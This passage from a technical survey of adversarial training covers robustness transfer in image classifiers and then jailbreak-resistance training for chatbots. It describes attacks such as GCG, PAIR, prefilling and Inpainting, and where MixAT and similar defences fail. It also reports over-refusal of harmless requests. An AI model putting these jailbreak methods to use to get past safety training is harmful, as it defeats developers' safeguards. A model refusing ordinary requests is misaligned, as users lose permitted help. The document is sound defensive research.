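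If one start in 30,000 had led to a much higher loss, 100,000 starts would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one. But random starts are less varied than they seem, because the network produces almost the same logits for all of them. All the runs also used gradient ascent on cross-entropy, so attacks using another loss might still cause more errors.

The other evidence came from attacks that Mądry and colleagues had not used in training. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy under 30 steps on the margin loss, compared with 45.8% under 20 steps on cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy of the network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 94.0% under 40 steps on the margin loss and 93.2% under 40 steps on cross-entropy. The margin loss caused no more errors than cross-entropy did, but without a count of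 the images misclassified under at least one of the two attacks, we can't tell whether the errors were on the same images.

Restarts also mattered more than the similar loss values suggest. On MNIST, 100-step PGD left 91.8% accuracy with one start and 89.3% with twenty.

### Later attacks on the same networks

Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES team put their networks on public leaderboards and invited others to attack them. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues used their per-class attack on both groups' networks. The table compares the robust accuracy first listed for each network with the results of much longer attacks. Ordinary PGD and the per-class attack used the same number of gradient steps. The last column counts an image as broken if any of Gowal and colleagues' attacks succeeded.

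| Network | First listed | Ordinary PGD | Per-class | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62 | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.18 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 45.21 | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.53 | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.05 |

Gowal and colleagues submitted slightly lower results for two networks, 88.36% for MNIST and 44.03% for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, because they added runs on the ordinary margin loss. The TRADES result stayed at 53.07%. Compared with the first listed figures, the MNIST network lost 1.3 points, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost 1.2 and the TRADES network lost 3.5, so they kept 99%, 97% and 94% of their measured robustness, respectively.

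Much of this small drop came from a better search. On the TRADES network, longer and better tuned PGD accounts for 2.8 of the 3.5 points, and the per-class losses for only 0.6. The tuning included a choice between cross-entropy and the margin loss, so the choice of loss may explain some of the 2.8 points. On MNIST, the per-class attack was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that restarts mattered much more there than the loss.

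Attacks with other search algorithms gave similar results. FAB, one of AutoAttack's components, left 44.51% accuracy on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and 53.44% on the TRADES network. An attack that guides its search with bounds on the network's outputs left 88.42% accuracy on MNIST. Later gradient attacks did find more errors, so the conjecture is not literally true, but for these networks the additional errors amounted to only a few percent of images.

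Newer networks on RobustBench show even smaller changes. Adding the per-class attack to AutoAttack lowered one large CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 65.88% to 65.87% and another's from 64.64% to 64.58%. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, MALT's choice of target classes lowered the top network's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

The exceptions are networks with unusual components. One CIFAR-10 entry adds a neural ODE, a layer defined by a differential equation, to an existing robust network. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the evaluators also used adversarial examples made on the original network. With MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25% under an attack that replaces the operation's gradient with a more useful approximation. In both cases, the usual attacks probably relied on misleading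 gradients, so their failure was not evidence of robustness.

### Robustness to other kinds of perturbation

Attacks with the same perturbation budget search the same set of altered images, even if their losses or algorithms differ. A network that classifies every image in that set correctly resists all of these attacks, so making it robust to one loss need not make it less robust to another. An attack that uses a different kind of perturbation can produce images that the training attack could not have found, however well it searched.

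In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested five kinds of perturbation on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three limited the change by its $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ norm, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. The fourth changed the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use, and the fifth, an elastic attack, warped the image by moving pixels. Six or seven budgets for each kind made 32 attacks. All of them used cross-entropy to push the image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, so differences between them come from the perturbation and not from the loss.

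Robustness to elastic attacks carried over poorly. Training with larger elastic budgets made the networks more robust to strong elastic attacks but less robust to every other kind. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks gave slightly lower accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks than $\ell_\infty$ training did, but higher accuracy under all the others.

Kang and colleagues also warn that the choice of attack budgets can lead to almost any conclusion. A network may seem to resist a new kind of attack only because the attack is too weak. MultiRobustBench, a later leaderboard for CIFAR-10, therefore tests each network against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths.

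In a follow-up study, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this into a score. For an attack $A$ with six budgets $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$, it is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the tested network's accuracy and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ itself achieved at that budget. A score of 100 means that a network is as robust as if its training had been designed for the attack. The held-out score in the table averages six attacks that none of these networks had trained on: $\ell_1$, elastic, JPEG, and artificial fog, snow and patterned noise. Budgets are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

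| Training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | $\ell_2$ score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

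Kang and colleagues conclude that current defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. The table supports a milder conclusion, because training at a moderate $\ell_\infty$ budget triples the held-out score. But raising the budget from 4 to 16 can undo part of this gain, as the held-out score falls by nearly five points while the $\ell_\infty$ score rises by 17. If we tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the network trained at 16 would seem much better than the one trained at 4.

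### When no classifier can resist both attacks

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple problem with an unavoidable trade-off between robustness to two kinds of perturbation. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

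Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, $\alpha$ is 2 and $p_0$ is 0.95, so $\eta$ is 0.02. Each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their sum has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. One attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, or 0.04, and another has an $\ell_1$ budget of 2.

| Classifier uses | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
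|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The $\ell_1$ attacker can reverse the strong feature by using its whole budget on it, which the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can't do. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift the sum by 400, compared with only 2 for the $\ell_1$ attacker.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy under these two attacks. When the label is +1, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower every weak feature by $2\eta$, changing its mean to $-\eta$. The strong feature is still +1 with probability $p_0$. When the label is −1, the weak features already have mean $-\eta$, and the $\ell_1$ attacker can reverse the strong feature so that it is +1 with probability $p_0$. The altered inputs then have the same distribution under both labels, so any answer that is right for one label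 is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged.

The result depends on the budgets. If the $\ell_\infty$ budget were 0.01 instead of 0.04, a classifier that used the sum would have 84.1% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 97.6% under the $\ell_1$ attack. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, in a variant of this problem, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes conflicts almost completely with robustness to small rotations and shifts. They stress that such data are far simpler than real images, so the theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable but does not show that it is unavoidable for photographs.

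### Networks trained on several perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh then trained some networks on a single kind of perturbation and others on several, using the average and worst-case rules. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, and the last column counts only images classified correctly under every attack in the row. The budgets were 0.3 ($\ell_\infty$), 10 ($\ell_1$) and 2 ($\ell_2$) on MNIST, and 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) and 2000/255 ($\ell_1$) on CIFAR-10.

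| Data | Training | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | $\ell_1$ only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | $\ell_2$ only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | Average | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| MNIST | Worst case | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ only | 71.0 | 16.4 | – | 16.4 |
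| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_1$ only | 53.4 | 66.2 | – | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 64.1 | 60.8 | – | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst case | 65.7 | 62.5 | – | 61.1 |

Robustness can transfer much better in one direction than in the other. On CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ training gave 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while $\ell_\infty$ training gave only 16.4% under $\ell_1$ attacks. On MNIST, $\ell_1$ training gave no robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

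Training on both kinds of attack helps, but it involves a trade-off. Without one, the best CIFAR-10 network could have matched the weaker of the two networks trained on a single attack, withstanding both attacks on 66.2% of the images. The worst-case rule reached 61.1%. On MNIST, the corresponding figures are 71.8% and 52.4%, a much larger gap, which Multi Steepest Descent and learned weights later narrowed.

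Gradient masking is part of the problem on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues reported that their $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network kept good accuracy against PGD attacks that could move an image up to a Euclidean distance of 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but their tests also included attacks that use only the network's decisions, not its gradients. Accuracy was 11.3% at a Euclidean distance of 2.

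They traced the masking to the network's first layer, which had learned filters of the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x - \epsilon)\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values by zero. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 1$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack can raise such a pixel only to 0.3, so the filter's output stays at zero. An $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 2 could turn four black pixels white and raise each filter's output to 0.7. But the filter's gradient is zero at a black pixel, so PGD gets no indication that this would help. The filter is a real defence against $\ell_\infty$ changes and only hides the errors that other changes cause.

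Networks trained on all three norms learned the same filters. The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had a lower loss under gradient-based $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. The training objective therefore favoured masking over real robustness, even though the attacks took many steps. Adding more gradient attacks to a mixture would not remove this incentive.

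Tramèr and Boneh also tested combined attacks that training had left out. Their affine attack uses a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of another on the same image. On CIFAR-10, worst-case training on $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations gave 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either kind, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combining $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes was much less effective, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that such combinations add nothing when the classifier is linear around the image.

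Robustness transfers better when the attack budgets overlap more. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 128/255 for $\ell_2$. A ResNet-18 trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks reached 44.37% against $\ell_\infty$ and 56.99% against $\ell_2$. Averaging the losses from both kinds of attack raised $\ell_2$ accuracy by 4.4 points to 61.34%, but lowered $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 4.9 points to 39.48%.

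The paper's own method, Generalist, avoids this trade-off by training a separate network on each kind of attack and periodically averaging the networks' weights. It reached 46.24% and 65.09% accuracy against the two attacks, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable at these budgets. But Generalist also averages the weights over time, which can improve robustness even without a second kind of attack. The paper's "union" accuracy is the mean of the two figures, so it doesn't measure how many images withstood both attacks.

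### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, give a condition under which robustness must carry over. Let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the sets of images that two attacks may produce from an image $x$, and let $r_1(x)$ and $r_2(x)$ be the greatest Euclidean distances by which each attack can move the network's logits for that image. $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the network's average losses under the two attacks. Apart from a term that shrinks as the number of images $n$ grows,

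$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( r_1(x_i) + r_2(x_i) \big)$$

The constant $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits and is $\sqrt{2}$ for cross-entropy. If neither attack can move the logits far from their original values, the two sets of altered logits must be close together, and so must the losses.

When two attack losses have the same budget, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the same set, so limiting how far the logits can move within that set also limits the gap for any other loss, including one left out of training. But the bound is loose. In the two-pixel example, the dog and horse attacks lead to cross-entropies of 0.82 and 0.53, a gap of 0.29, while the bound is about 2.4.

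For a new kind of perturbation, the bound gives no such guarantee, because training on $C_1$ alone leaves the second term uncontrolled. Dai and colleagues nevertheless found that a penalty on the change in the logits improved robustness to attacks introduced later. They first trained a network on one attack, then briefly retrained it as each new one appeared. Retraining on a new attack made the network less robust to the old ones, and the penalty reduced this effect. It raised accuracy against the worst of three kinds of attack ($\ell_2$ changes, spatial warping and recolouring) by 5.48%. The penalty resembles adversarial logit pairing, so tests of it should check for gradient masking.

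### Leaving one attack out of the mixture

The most direct test of transfer is to train on all attacks but one and then attack with the one left out. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) did this with five detectors of faked faces. The attacks were FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, an attack designed for such detectors that alters an image's frequency patterns as well as its pixels. All had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 9/255.

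The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, so lower is better. The attacker made these images on an undefended detector with the same architecture. "Same data" means that the training and test images came from the same collection of faces. The figures for training on all three attacks are averages of the published results for the individual detectors.

| Attack | Undefended, same data | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Undefended, new data | Trained on the other two, new data |
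|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 29.7 | 0.1 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 29.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 35.7 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 64.1 |

On familiar data, training on two of the three attacks reduced the error rate under the held-out attack by 60 to 70% as much as training on all three. On a new collection of faces, the same training made the detectors worse than undefended ones under every held-out attack. Even training on all three attacks raised the average error rate on the new data from 53.0% to 59.1%. Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes, since the detectors were also less accurate on clean images from the new collection.

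Training on two attacks did not always protect against the third better than training on one. Averaged over the detectors, held-out PGD succeeded about half of the time after training on FGSM or FPBA alone, and 29.7% of the time after training on both. But held-out FPBA succeeded 29.5% of the time after training on PGD alone, and 35.7% after training on PGD and FGSM. The total number of altered training images was fixed, so adding FGSM halved the number of PGD examples.

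Serrano and colleagues made all the altered images in advance on undefended detectors, and these images made up a fifth of the training set. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the attacks never adapted to the network being trained, which probably reduced transfer. The network could learn to recognise the attacks' traces without becoming robust to other changes within the budget. This would explain why FGSM still succeeded 31% of the time after training on PGD, a stronger attack with the same loss and budget. The test attacks did not adapt to the defended detectors either, so the low error rates after training on all three are probably too favourable.

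Most other recent leave-one-out tests concern detectors that try to spot attacks, not classifiers that try to answer correctly despite them:

- *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on examples from a single-step attack and PGD. It recognised every Carlini-Wagner example in its test, with an overall accuracy of 97.5%.
- In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), training on FGSM alone gave 99.8% average accuracy on other gradient attacks. On TIPIM, the attack least like the others, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms fell to 84%.
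- *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers prompts meant to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Its detector caught an average of 99.98% of the prompts from families left out of training.
- In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), tuning the detection threshold on the remaining families gave an F1 score of only 0.45 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.

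High scores in these tests show that different attacks can leave similar traces. They are weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid those traces.

### How much robustness carries over

The table puts the CIFAR-10 results for losses and perturbation types on the same scale by dividing a network's accuracy under a held-out attack by that of a network trained on that attack. The first row uses the ResNet-18 comparison by Gao and colleagues, and the others use the results of Tramèr and Boneh, including those for rotations and shifts.

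| Trained on | Held-out attack | Accuracy | Accuracy if trained on it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Margin loss | 49.2 | 51.1 | 96% |
| $\ell_1$ changes | $\ell_\infty$ changes | 53.4 | 71.0 | 75% |
| $\ell_\infty$ changes | $\ell_1$ changes | 16.4 | 66.2 | 25% |
| $\ell_\infty$ changes | Rotations and shifts | 8.9 | 82.5 | 11% |
| Rotations and shifts | $\ell_\infty$ changes | 0.0 | 71.0 | 0% |

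After multi-step training with one loss, nearly all robustness carries over to attacks that use another loss with the same budget. Training on a mixture of losses can therefore add only a few points, and a better search with one loss may add as much. The training method can weaken this transfer, as it did with GAIRAT, which lost more than ten points when the attack switched to the margin loss.

Whether robustness carries over from one attack algorithm to another depends on whether the network's gradients are reliable. The networks from Mądry and colleagues lost about one point of accuracy to later attacks, and the neural ODE lost seven. In the extreme case, networks trained on single-step attacks can lose all robustness to multi-step attacks.

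The share of robustness that carries over from one perturbation type to another ranges from three quarters to none, even on one dataset. Adding the second type to training can recover tens of percentage points of accuracy against it, but usually lowers accuracy against the first type somewhat. Papers on "multi-attack" training often report gains of this size, but because these gains come from adding a perturbation type, they don't show how much a mixture of losses could achieve within a single perturbation budget.

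## Language models trained against several attack objectives

Developers also use adversarial training to keep chatbots refusing harmful requests when someone tries to trick them into answering. The method still has an inner search and a weight update, but a language model writes text instead of choosing from a short list of classes. Its reply is wrong if it gives harmful help that the model should have refused. Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets such help. An automated judge, often another language model, usually decides which replies contain it.

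Attacks on language models can optimize different objectives, just as attacks on images can maximize different losses. But few studies vary only the objective. Most mixtures of attacks combine different ways of altering the request but use a single objective for the gradient search.

### Attacks on words and on embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into an embedding, a vector of numbers. A chatbot user can change only the tokens, and a small gradient step from one token's embedding rarely reaches another's. Attacks on text therefore need a slower search. GCG, one of the best-known attacks, uses gradients to choose extra tokens to add to a request.

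During training, the developer can change the embeddings directly, and PGD then works much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call training against such attacks continuous adversarial training (CAT). Their attack takes ten steps and can move each token's embedding by 5 to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Altering a request takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks.

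The altered embeddings usually match no real words, so every attack on text is a held-out attack for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with a low loss under the embedding attack also had a low loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. Their reported significance level implies that they compared only four models. CAT made most models more robust to PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, but PAIR still succeeded often on two of the five models.

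Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea to a network's hidden layers by perturbing their activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb four layers at once, each with its own limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm.

### Three attack objectives

Let $c$ be a refusal, $r$ a harmful answer and $\delta$ the change to the embeddings or activations for a request $x$. The attack can maximise any of these:

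$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Lower the refusal:} \quad & -\log P(c \mid x+\delta) \\
\text{Raise the harmful answer:} \quad & \log P(r \mid x+\delta) \\
\text{Both:} \quad & \log P(r \mid x+\delta) + \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x+\delta)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

An attack that lowers the probability of a refusal maximizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with the refusal as the correct class. An attack that raises the probability of a harmful answer fixes its target in advance, as a per-class attack does. Xhonneux and colleagues use the harmful-answer objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues combine both objectives in their experiments on harmful requests.

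Suppose a model can reply to a request with a refusal, a harmful answer or something else, such as nonsense or a change of subject. An attack can change the request into any of three versions, A, B and C.

| | Unchanged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a harmful answer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Probability of anything else | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
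| Lower the refusal | 0.11 | **2.30** | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Raise the harmful answer | −3.91 | −3.00 | **−0.69** | −0.80 |
| Both | −6.21 | −3.10 | −1.29 | **−0.96** |

Each objective leads to a different version. An attack that only lowers the probability of refusal leads to A, where the model almost never refuses but gives the harmful answer only 5% of the time. Training on A would teach the model little about B, where it gives that answer half the time. If the model could only refuse or give the harmful answer, all three objectives would rank the versions in the same order, just as cross-entropy and the margin loss give the same ranking when there are two classes.

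Real attacks also use particular texts for $c$ and $r$. Xhonneux and colleagues use the same short apology as the safe reply to every request. An attack that lowers the probability of that apology might only make the model refuse in different words. An attack that raises the probability of one harmful text may also miss other harmful answers.

The gap between the objectives may be smaller in practice, because a chatbot that stops refusing will often do what it is told. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argue that attacks on language models share one mechanism, the removal of an internal feature that the model uses to refuse. They train models with this feature removed and report that three models became more robust to a wide range of attacks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) objects that removing a single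 refusal feature tends to produce direct compliance rather than varied harmful behaviour. It proposes a latent attack that needs no target text.

### Changing only the objective

The best evidence on the choice of objective comes from an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, a chatbot with openly available weights. They compared the combined objective with one that only makes refusal less likely, keeping the rest of the training method the same.

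Training with the combined objective worked well against attacks on text, although the training had used none of them. The table compares it with refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but involves no attack. Figures are percentages, and those for the two trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | Harmless requests answered |
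|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| With the combined attack | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 |

When the attack used in training only made a refusal less likely, the trained model was about as robust or slightly less robust in most tests, but much less robust to GCG and prefilling. It also lost less of its general ability. GCG searches for tokens that make a chosen harmful reply more likely, and prefilling supplies the beginning of the reply. Both steer the model towards a harmful text, which the training attack did not do. This looks like the problem of unseen failures in image classifiers, although the experiment included no test for gradient masking.

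The experiment shows that adding the harmful answer to the objective helps, but not that a mixture is better than its strongest objective alone, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not test an attack that only makes the harmful answer more likely. They use that kind of attack in their work on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget a subject, but they don't compare objectives there.

Xhonneux and colleagues come close to proposing the missing experiment. In simplified form, their weight update minimises

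$$\log P(r \mid x+\delta) - \log P(c \mid x+\delta) - \log P(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where $y_u$ is a good reply to a harmless request $x_u$. If each complete reply were a class, the first two terms together would be the per-class margin. The update thus lowers the harmful answer and raises the refusal, but both terms use the same $\delta$, from an attack that only raises the harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest computing a separate attack for each term, which would be mixture training in the strict sense. They left it for future work because of the extra compute.

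A method can have two terms in its weight update without using a mixture of attack losses. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), for example, combines training to refuse with training to unlearn harmful answers, and both objectives belong to the defence.

### MixAT and the at-least-one measure

*MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on embeddings with attacks on words. Its word-level attack paraphrases the request using persuasion strategies. For each batch, MixAT either paraphrases the requests or leaves them as they are, with equal probability by default, and then runs the embedding attack on the result. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on either a paraphrase or an embedding attack, but never both at once.

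The paper also introduces an at-least-one attack success rate, which counts a request as broken if any attack in the test succeeds on it. This is the counterpart of AutoAttack's combined count.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a chatbot that almost never refuses before this training. Each defended model trained for 300 steps. The at-least-one column covers seven tests, including the plain request. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

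| Training | Paraphrase | PAIR | GCG | At least one | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Embedding attack only | 47.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 45.6 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT, half paraphrases | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT, half paraphrased | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT, all paraphrased | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 93.6 |
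| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training against either attack alone leaves about three quarters of the requests open to at least one attack. Training on paraphrases protects against rewritten requests but not against GCG, and training on embeddings does roughly the opposite. Alternating between the two attacks lowers the share of requests open to at least one attack to 22.5%, and running one on top of the other lowers it a little further. PAIR was held out of training for every model in the table, and GCG for all but the last.

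The gain also appears on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, the at-least-one rate was 82.5% after CAT, 100% after training on paraphrases and 7.5% after MixAT. These differences are far bigger than those that mixtures of losses produce on image classifiers. They resemble the gains from adding a new perturbation type. A paraphrase counts as a new type because small changes to the embeddings of the original request may not be able to reproduce it.

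MixAT's results cannot isolate the effect of the loss, because its gradient search always raises the probability of a harmful answer, while the comparison changes the method of attack. The paper's comparison of CAT with LAT cannot isolate it either, because these methods differ both in their objective and in which part of the network they perturb.

The tests use only 40 harmful requests, so each request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The attack results also vary by chance. Three rounds of attacks on one CAT model gave at-least-one rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, while three rounds on a MixAT model gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. MixAT's advantage over CAT is clearly larger than this variation. On a larger set of 240 requests, with GCG excluded from the attacks, the rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

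MixAT's smaller advantage over DualAT is less certain for any one setting, but MixAT had the lower at-least-one rate at eight of the nine paraphrase shares tested, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Neither method had a clear best share.

Adapting the attacks to the model during training also matters. When all the altered requests came from the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded at least doubled, reaching 25% on Zephyr-7B and 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. Using GCG for just a tenth of the training attacks improved robustness further but raised training time on Zephyr-7B from about two hours to sixteen.

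### An attack that MixAT had not seen

A new attack can raise the at-least-one rate sharply. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against an attack called Inpainting. The attack uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate natural-sounding requests that are likely to get a harmful answer.

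Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates such requests for the training set and then runs the embedding attack on them. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
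| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated requests only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

MixAT resists the familiar attacks but fails on 77% of the behaviours under Inpainting, and on 75% with Qwen2.5-14B. For CAT, LAT and MixAT, the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeds equals the share for Inpainting alone. Inpainting therefore finds every failure that the other attacks find, and testing with more of the familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem.

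DAT trained on requests from the same generator that Inpainting uses, though for a different set of harmful behaviours, so Inpainting is not a held-out attack for it. DAT is about as robust as CAT against the attacks that neither method trained on. Its large gain is on the kind of request that it added to training.

Combining generated requests with the embedding attack is still useful. DAT, which uses both, resists Best-of-N and Inpainting fairly well, while generated requests alone leave the model open to Best-of-N and the embedding attack alone leaves it open to Inpainting. CAT and DAT use the same attack objective, so this benefit comes from more varied starting requests. Increasing the number of generated requests per behaviour from one to sixteen lowered Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%.

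Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails because it relies on attacks tailored to a particular model, such as GCG. This can explain only part of the failure, because such attacks make up 10% of the training mixture in the published recipe for MixAT with GCG, while paraphrases, which are not tailored to a model, make up 45%. MixAT may also fail because the paraphrases are too unlike the generated requests.

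Inpainting also shows the risk of testing with only one family of attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which tests mainly with attacks that add tokens, reports that GCG succeeded only 2% of the time against a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with LAT. Inpainting succeeded 94% of the time against a similar model trained with LAT.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

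A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so studies also measure how often a defended model answers harmless requests. The figures in the last column of the MixAT table come from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests written to sound dangerous. A simpler test by Xhonneux and colleagues uses 40 everyday requests phrased like the harmful ones in the training data. R2D2 had refused even a request to tell a story, and in *MixAT* it answered only 30% of the everyday requests on Zephyr-7B, compared with 97.5% for CAT.

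Mixing attacks does not consistently raise or lower the share of XSTest requests a model answers. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT answered 74.0%, compared with 50.0% for CAT trained on its usual longer schedule. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT answered 40.0%, compared with 48.4% for CAT and 98.0% for the original model. The results also vary widely by chance. Three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed had the same at-least-one rate, 12.5%, but answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests. The 93.6% for MixAT with all requests paraphrased may therefore be partly luck.

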